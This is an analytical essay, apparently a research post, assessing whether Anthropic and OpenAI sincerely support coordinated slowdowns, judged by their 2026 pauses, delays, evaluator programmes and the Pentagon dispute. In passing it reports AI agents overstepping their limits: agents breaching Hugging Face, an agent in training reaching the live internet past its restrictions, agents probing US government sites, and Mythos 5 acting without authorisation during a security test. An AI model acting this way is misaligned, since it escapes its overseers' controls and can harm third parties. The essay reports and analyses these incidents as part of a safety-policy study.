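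The refusal was expensive, but the size of the loss is uncertain. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, though as a plaintiff Anthropic has reason to emphasize its losses. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei had assured customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected, but some may have left anyway. Even a much smaller loss would make the refusal more expensive than most of the safety measures Anthropic has endorsed.

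Amodei also says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This was a sacrifice too, but it fits the company's wish to keep China behind, so it is weaker evidence that Anthropic can resist competitive pressure.

### Did a rival fill the gap?

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the day after Anthropic refused. The agreement let the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". This appears to match the coordination defence's prediction that when a careful company refuses, a competitor gets the contract and the customer still gets its AI.

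OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed the same two prohibitions as Anthropic and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also kept its models in the cloud, under its own safety controls, and had its own engineers involved. The contract was less strict than the list, because its clause on autonomous weapons applied only where law or policy already required human control. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that the company's claims about domestic surveillance appeared misleading at best.

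On 2 March OpenAI announced new language that ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had described four days earlier. Notebookcheck reports that the change followed concerns that the deal could enable mass surveillance. Fortune (2026) notes that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position. Anthropic's refusal had made the issue public, so it probably helped bring about the stricter wording. Its effect still depends on what counts as deliberate and on OpenAI's willingness to confront its customer.

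The Pentagon didn't treat the two companies as interchangeable either. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports the judge's finding that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling the company a risk.

A rival filled the gap within a day, but public pressure then made its terms stricter. The labs are mostly right that someone else will always do the work, but their claim is a much less reliable guide to how it will be done. The episode gives only limited support for pausing alone, because Anthropic could refuse a customer without letting its models fall behind.

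The same argument has come up among investors. One of Anthropic's first backers says that the company would easily have found other money, so declining to invest would not have slowed AI much. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who turned down the chance to invest, doesn't accept that argument in his own case. He didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favor, and investing could have biased him even if the company didn't need his money.

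### Telling strategy from drift

Samin argues that Anthropic's changes of mind all bring it closer to OpenAI, whereas honest learning would move it in both directions. This is suggestive, but labs that face the same technology and the same politics might learn the same lessons. Four questions would make a better test:

1. Did the lab state the limit beforehand?
2. Did it record what the concession would cost?
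3. Did the promised benefit arrive?
4. Has the lab ever rejected a competitive argument?

The first three apply to each decision, and the fourth to the lab as a whole.

| Decision | Limit stated beforehand | Cost recorded | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing frontier models | Only in private, in disputed words | No public account | Research and influence, but more racing |
| Narrower security rule, 2025 | Yes, in the policy | It gave its reasons | It released Opus 4 with the other safeguards ready |
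| Gulf investment, 2025 | Yes, in its earlier choices | Yes, in a private memo | Plenty of capital, perhaps more than it needed |
| Stock market listing, 2026 | The 2023 promise to keep finances ready for a pause | Yes, as risks to investors | Money, with any safety benefit still to come |
| Refusing the Pentagon, 2026 | Yes, in its contracts | Yes, in lost business | Partial, through OpenAI's stricter terms |

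Anthropic has not given way to competition every time. It refused to sign the Pentagon's contract even though OpenAI was about to sign. Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, although he expected another provider to take over. The refusal makes it harder for Anthropic to fully justify its other compromises by arguing that a competitor would act if it didn't.

But Anthropic was refusing to let a customer use its models in certain ways. It usually gave up limits on its own growth. It released frontier models, dropped the promise to keep its finances ready for a pause, took on enormous computing bills, and withdrew the pause pledge. Some of these decisions were defensible, and its short delays and decisions to hold models back are counterexamples. Still, the pattern suggests that Anthropic resists competitive arguments better when they concern what others do with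 its models than when they concern how fast it builds them.

Samin suggests that employees write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has done something similar, keeping a private list of events that would make them quit, including a severe or willful violation of the RSP. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay. A critic asked why the February rewrite didn't qualify, which shows that even written limits leave a lot of room for interpretation. A company could make its own list more useful by publishing it and stating the most it would concede in total. Staff could then compare each new compromise with the company's original position as well as its current one.

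## What each position predicts and what the labs did in 2026

Critics and the labs give different explanations for why no lab will promise to stop alone. Outsiders can't observe a lab's motives, but they can see whether it slows down, when, and for how long. The two explanations predict different behavior in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work.

### What to expect from each account

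If the labs are simply racing, then:

- they slow down only after an incident, or when slowing down costs them little
- they speed up again before a rival gains anything
- they stay vague about what would make them slow down, and for how long

If they sincerely believe the coordination defence, then:

- they make offers that are concrete enough for rivals to check
- they slow down when a rival does
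- they slow down alone as far as their lead allows

Neither account predicts that a lab would halt for long on its own. A racing lab wouldn't want to, and a lab that believed the coordination defence would think it harmful. Critics are right that no lab has stopped for long, but this doesn't favour either account.

Short slowdowns also fit both accounts. A sincere lab that uses part of its lead to slow down will speed up again before anybody overtakes it, and so will a racing lab that wants to look careful. The more useful questions are whether an incident forced the slowdown, how much of its lead the lab used, and whether it told its rivals what it was doing.

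Anyone who draws up these lists in December already knows how the year went and can easily choose predictions that suit one side. The scores below are therefore less reliable than scores for predictions written in January would be.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI was the first to announce a slowdown. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 7 August the company was slowing work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller tests, according to TechSpot.

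OpenAI's agents had compromised Hugging Face the month before. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach, but that the breach had shown how urgent they were (Fortune, 2026). Astra was not involved in the breach. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that the pause was narrower than the word "pause" implies.

This was the closest any lab came in 2026 to a public test of a written stopping condition. Fortune had pointed out in July that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promised a halt at the critical level. OpenAI partly passed the test. It acted while still unsure whether Astra had reached that level, as a cautious company should. But it stopped some training rather than all development, and it only had to specify adequate safeguards to resume, which was an easy condition to meet.

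The company was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. The pause offers some encouragement to supporters of written conditions, because a company that had one did slow down. Karnofsky could reply that two weeks is short, and that OpenAI, like Anthropic, started revising its condition once a model came close to meeting it.

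The second pause was shorter and much broader. On 20 September an AI agent in training gained access to the live internet, which OpenAI's safety argument had assumed was impossible. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and after testing the system further.

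OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. But Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) puts the decision to halt on 25 September or soon after, within hours of OpenAI disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. The full pause may therefore have lasted only about a week. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

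During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation. If it firmly adopts the idea, the lack of a good argument would be enough to stop a run, without anyone having to prove danger. That would help solve the problem Karnofsky found with biological weapons, where Anthropic could prove neither safety nor danger.

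OpenAI later said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) gives no figure for it. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, may be better evidence of how much OpenAI gives up for safety. If the 20% applied to everything OpenAI runs, which it may not, a year of monitoring would use as much computing power as OpenAI would lose by shutting down completely for about ten weeks. Measured in computing power, the monitoring could be a far larger sacrifice than either pause.

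Between the two pauses, OpenAI made a promise similar to the one Anthropic had withdrawn. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would "slow or stop the development or deployment of systems we cannot sufficiently safeguard" when going ahead posed an unacceptable risk. The sentence makes no exception for what rivals do, but it refers to the Preparedness Framework, whose 2025 version included one, and OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable.

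### Anthropic's quieter slowdowns

Anthropic's first act of restraint in 2026 was to hold Mythos back from general sale, which it did without an accident forcing it to. But holding back a finished model does not stop a lab from training the next one, and by June Anthropic was selling a successor, Mythos 5. It suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 three days after launch, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *Anthropic suspends its most powerful AI models* reports that the US government ordered the suspension, so it doesn't count as a voluntary slowdown.

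The summer pause is harder to interpret. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause followed two incidents it had reported in late July. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute.

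Yet on 14 August Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Several weeks from late July would end around mid-August or later, so some training was probably still paused or had only just restarted when Anthropic said this. Both statements could be true, since a company can pause as a precaution without thinking it has to, but readers of the August statement would not have guessed that Anthropic had paused any training.

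This secrecy counts against Anthropic under the coordination defence. A lab that wants its rivals to slow down should tell them when it pauses, because a pause they don't know about can't reassure them. When OpenAI announced its own pause four days later, journalists wrote that it had been the first to back down. But a company that paused mainly for publicity would hardly have kept the pause secret for weeks. Anthropic may have wanted to finish investigating.

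In November Amodei confirmed that the embedded evaluators he had promised had started work. Anthropic had announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six would come from METR. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models) teams. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. He wanted better security for the model weights and better alignment.

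Anthropic also adopted the 14-day wait. Amodei called such measures "first steps" that the company hoped to formalize over time, so for now it could drop them without breaking a formal commitment.

| Slowdown | What stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | General release, not training | The model's hacking abilities | Until Anthropic judged wider release safe enough |
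| Anthropic's summer pause | Some training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in July | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible critical abilities | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent's access to the live internet | Up to 11 days |
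| Anthropic's November delay | Pre-training of the next model | No specific incident | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new model in research on more capable ones | No specific incident | 14 days per model |

### The endorsements of 12 September

Amodei published his call to pace the frontier at 10 a.m. in Washington on Saturday 12 September. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay pointed in the right direction but the details still needed work. Musk's reply surprised people because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

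Altman, at least, was already moving in this direction. The previous day, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, described a company meeting where Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Three days before the essay, Lehane had written that OpenAI wanted to build industry standards "with or without government support", including for when development should slow or stop. So Amodei probably didn't change OpenAI's position, but he gave the other executives a text they could all publicly endorse.

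Endorsing a slower pace committed the labs to very little. None of the replies that Berkowitz quotes specifies a date, how much to slow down, or who would check. OpenAI had released Astra nine days earlier, which put it in a good position to call for a slower pace. Altman's most costly announcement that day was that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This does delay raising money, although a company can have several reasons for postponing a listing.

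Late that night, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. This was a test set in advance, unlike most of the critics' predictions.

Both companies passed Sacks's test as literally stated. OpenAI paused within two weeks and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, and neither waited for a law. But Sacks didn't say how long a slowdown had to last, and OpenAI was responding to a flaw in its own security rather than to him.

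Passing Sacks's test also proves little. A company that wanted favorable regulation would accept a short delay to make its requests look sincere. Anthropic announced its delay in the same essay as its proposals for legislation, which is consistent with either that motive or sincerity. Sacks was also asking the labs to prove their honesty by doing something he thought would help China, since he had spent the day promoting the argument that slowing down lets adversaries catch up.

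Coverage of the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic mentions no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Musk's company. Those two companies may have slowed some work privately, as Anthropic did for several weeks, but a private slowdown would not reassure anyone else.

### Whether rivals matched the pauses or exploited them

OpenAI announced a pause in August, and Anthropic disclosed its own two weeks later. Each company was reacting mainly to what its own models had done, although the timing can make the pauses look coordinated. Roon, an online commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, credited the employees' letter on pacing for both pauses and hoped the labs would act before the next disaster rather than after it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions.

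OpenAI's September pause gave Anthropic a better opportunity. Two weeks after Amodei had called for labs to slow down together, his closest competitor stopped training its most capable models. Anthropic could have announced a matching pause until OpenAI resumed, at almost no risk. There is no sign that it did. The public learned of the full pause less than a week before it ended, and a company needs time to rearrange its research, though a lab that had been waiting for its rivals to stop might have had a plan ready.

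OpenAI had a similar opportunity in November. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities, but they did not announce a delay of their own. The next day, Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anybody else would slow down. By 5 December nobody had publicly matched the delay, but five days is too short to judge.

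The labs have been quicker to copy each other's safeguards. In mid-November, about two months after Amodei's commitment, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication. Both companies have built systems that automatically interrupt a model when it appears to be misbehaving. This fits Amodei's claim that good practices spread, but OpenAI had already brought in outside reviewers after the Hugging Face break-in, and the White House accord had asked companies for outside checks.

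The coordination defence also predicts that rivals will take advantage of a lab that stops. No rival visibly did so in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, but such models take far longer to develop than the 11 days OpenAI had stopped for. The lack of exploitation suggests that labs can take more pauses of this size without losing much to rivals. It doesn't refute the labs' defence, because the pauses were too short and too partial to give rivals much to exploit.

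### How concrete the offers were

Anthropic's November measures were fairly concrete. They set periods of six weeks and 14 days, and evaluators inside the company could check whether it kept to them. But neither measure was an offer to another lab. Anthropic did not say it would wait six more weeks if OpenAI waited too, or double its 14 days if Google DeepMind adopted the same rule.

OpenAI's November proposal is addressed to every frontier lab. It suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. A lower score means better predictions, and OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to an IQ for models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki had proposed the plan a week earlier. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each threshold, and the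 first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

Perplexity is easy to calculate, and auditors could compare every lab's models on the same secret texts. But it mainly measures what a model learned in pre-training. A lab could hold its score steady while making the model much more capable through reinforcement learning, the stage that both OpenAI and Anthropic linked to their summer incidents. A limit on perplexity would need a second limit on reinforcement learning, or labs would move their effort there.

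As Constantin notes, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same. Their statement has no exception for rivals either, but it applies to an extreme outcome, like Amodei's remark that Anthropic "would stop", and no other lab could use it to tell whether OpenAI should pause its next model.

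The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that in October Altman took employees through three proposals for pacing that the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would discover how difficult it is to get every frontier developer to agree. This difficulty partly excuses vague proposals for the whole industry, but not vagueness about what OpenAI would do if one named rival slowed down.

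### Fourteen days and ninety

Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone, about four to six and a half times as long as the 14 days Anthropic sets for itself.

If a lab finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep its researchers from using their newest model about 12% of the time, and the legal wait would do so 50% to 75% of the time. If the lab finished one every 60 days, the 14-day wait would apply 23% of the time, but even the shortest legal wait would keep researchers permanently one model behind. These intervals are illustrative, but the longer wait becomes much stricter as progress accelerates, which is when Amodei thinks it matters most.

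The coordination defence predicts a gap of this kind. If a lab loses ground by waiting alone, it should wait less than it would if every lab had to wait. It is harder to judge whether 14 days is the longest Anthropic can wait without losing its place. Amodei estimates that American labs are usually no more than a few months apart. Each day of waiting shortens a lead by less than a day, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Anthropic could probably have waited a month, and it hasn't explained publicly why it chose two weeks.

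Critics could suspect that Anthropic already needs about two weeks to test a new model before using it, in which case the rule changes almost nothing. The embedded evaluators could settle this by checking how soon its researchers began using earlier models. If they began on the first day, the wait is a small but real sacrifice.

### What the share price says about cost

Anthropic's shares reportedly rose about 8% on news of its delay. At its stock market listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, the gain would be about $120 billion, more than the company had raised by selling shares eleven days earlier.

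The company's value may have risen by $120 billion because investors had expected worse news, or were relieved that it was still selling its current models as usual. They may also have thought the delay made an accident, or another government order like the one in June, less likely. Prices of newly listed shares jump around a lot, and one morning's trading can't separate these explanations or show that investors thought the delay itself was worth $120 billion.

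Even so, the rise is awkward for both sides. It weakens the delay as a costly signal, but it also weakens the labs' long-standing claim that commercial pressure makes it very hard to slow down alone. If investors reward a six-week delay, Anthropic can't blame them for stopping it from delaying longer until it has tried a longer delay.

But a share price reflects expected profit, and a delay can also hurt a lab in ways the price doesn't show. Anthropic may have given up some of its research lead, which Amodei considers important for safety and for influence over other labs. He writes that the company has often sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks" of that lead for its mission. If the share price rose when the company lost part of its lead, that would suggest only that investors care less about the lead than he does.

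### Other reasons to slow down

Several explanations for the slowdowns don't depend on either account of what the labs want.

Any sensible company, even one that cared little about safety, would stop a training run after an agent got past its network restrictions. OpenAI's September pause is therefore very weak evidence about its sincerity, although pausing all its most capable models went further than repairing the one run. Both summer pauses are somewhat stronger evidence about the sincerity of the labs involved. Anthropic's November delay is much stronger evidence, because it came four months after the company's worst incidents.

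Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a regulatory crackdown on somebody else's terms. The midterm elections were 51 days away when the executives endorsed Amodei's essay, and members of Congress were demanding action. But the administration opposed slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that week, "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. During OpenAI's September pause, Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Lehane had also asked Congress for mandatory rules and endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. OpenAI may have been trying to shape the rules, but it seems unlikely that it was trying to escape them.

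A lab has a selfish reason to slow down when staff it can't replace are frightened. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior people had already gone. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but also said that Anthropic was trying its best.

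A lab gives up less by pausing if it has a better use for the chips. Siddiqui reports that by 11 September, demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Two weeks later it paused much of its training, and it may have been able to use some of the idle chips to serve customers. That would have reduced what OpenAI gave up by pausing, but there is no evidence that it was the reason for the pause. It can't explain the August pause, because Astra hadn't come out yet.

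Nolan notes that Anthropic announced its November delay while facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, which was once its closest ally. The company recruits from that community and needs its approval more than most companies do.

Outsiders can't tell how much each of these causes mattered. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. Each case probably had several causes. The incidents best explain the timing of the summer and September pauses, while pressure from staff and critics may explain how the labs talked about them.

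### The score so far

| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Racing labs slow down only after incidents or when it is cheap | Three of the four training pauses followed incidents, and the fourth seems to have been cheap | Mostly right |
| Racing labs speed up again before a rival gains | OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's summer pause were short | Right, but sincere labs would do this too |
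| Racing labs stay vague | OpenAI said in September what it needed to fix before resuming, but no lab has said how long it would slow down next time | Partly right |
| Sincere labs make checkable offers | Anthropic admitted evaluators and set a 14-day wait, but offered rivals no specific bargain | Partly right |
| Sincere labs match a rival that slows down | The labs copied each other's safeguards but not each other's pauses | Mostly wrong so far |
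| Sincere labs slow down alone within their lead | Anthropic did in November, but used little of its lead | Partly right |

The results slightly favor the critics, but their predictions were also easier to satisfy. Almost any short slowdown counts as a small sacrifice, and almost any company statement is vague about something. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos fits their predictions poorly, because the company gave up sales without an accident forcing it to. But Anthropic limited the sale of a model, which it has generally found easier than limiting the training of the next one.

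OpenAI announced its pauses promptly and stopped more of its work in September than Anthropic is known to have stopped at any time. But each of its pauses followed a security failure or a model that might have crossed a line. Anthropic was less open in the summer, but it slowed down in November without an obvious emergency. A lab that sincerely believed the coordination defence would probably have been as open as OpenAI and as willing to act early as Anthropic.

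The prediction about matching is the most informative of the six, because a lab whose rivals have stopped would stop too in an assurance game but continue in a prisoner's dilemma. Most of the pauses in 2026 ended before other labs could respond. Anthropic's delay will last until at least January, which gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind about a month to announce that they will also wait.
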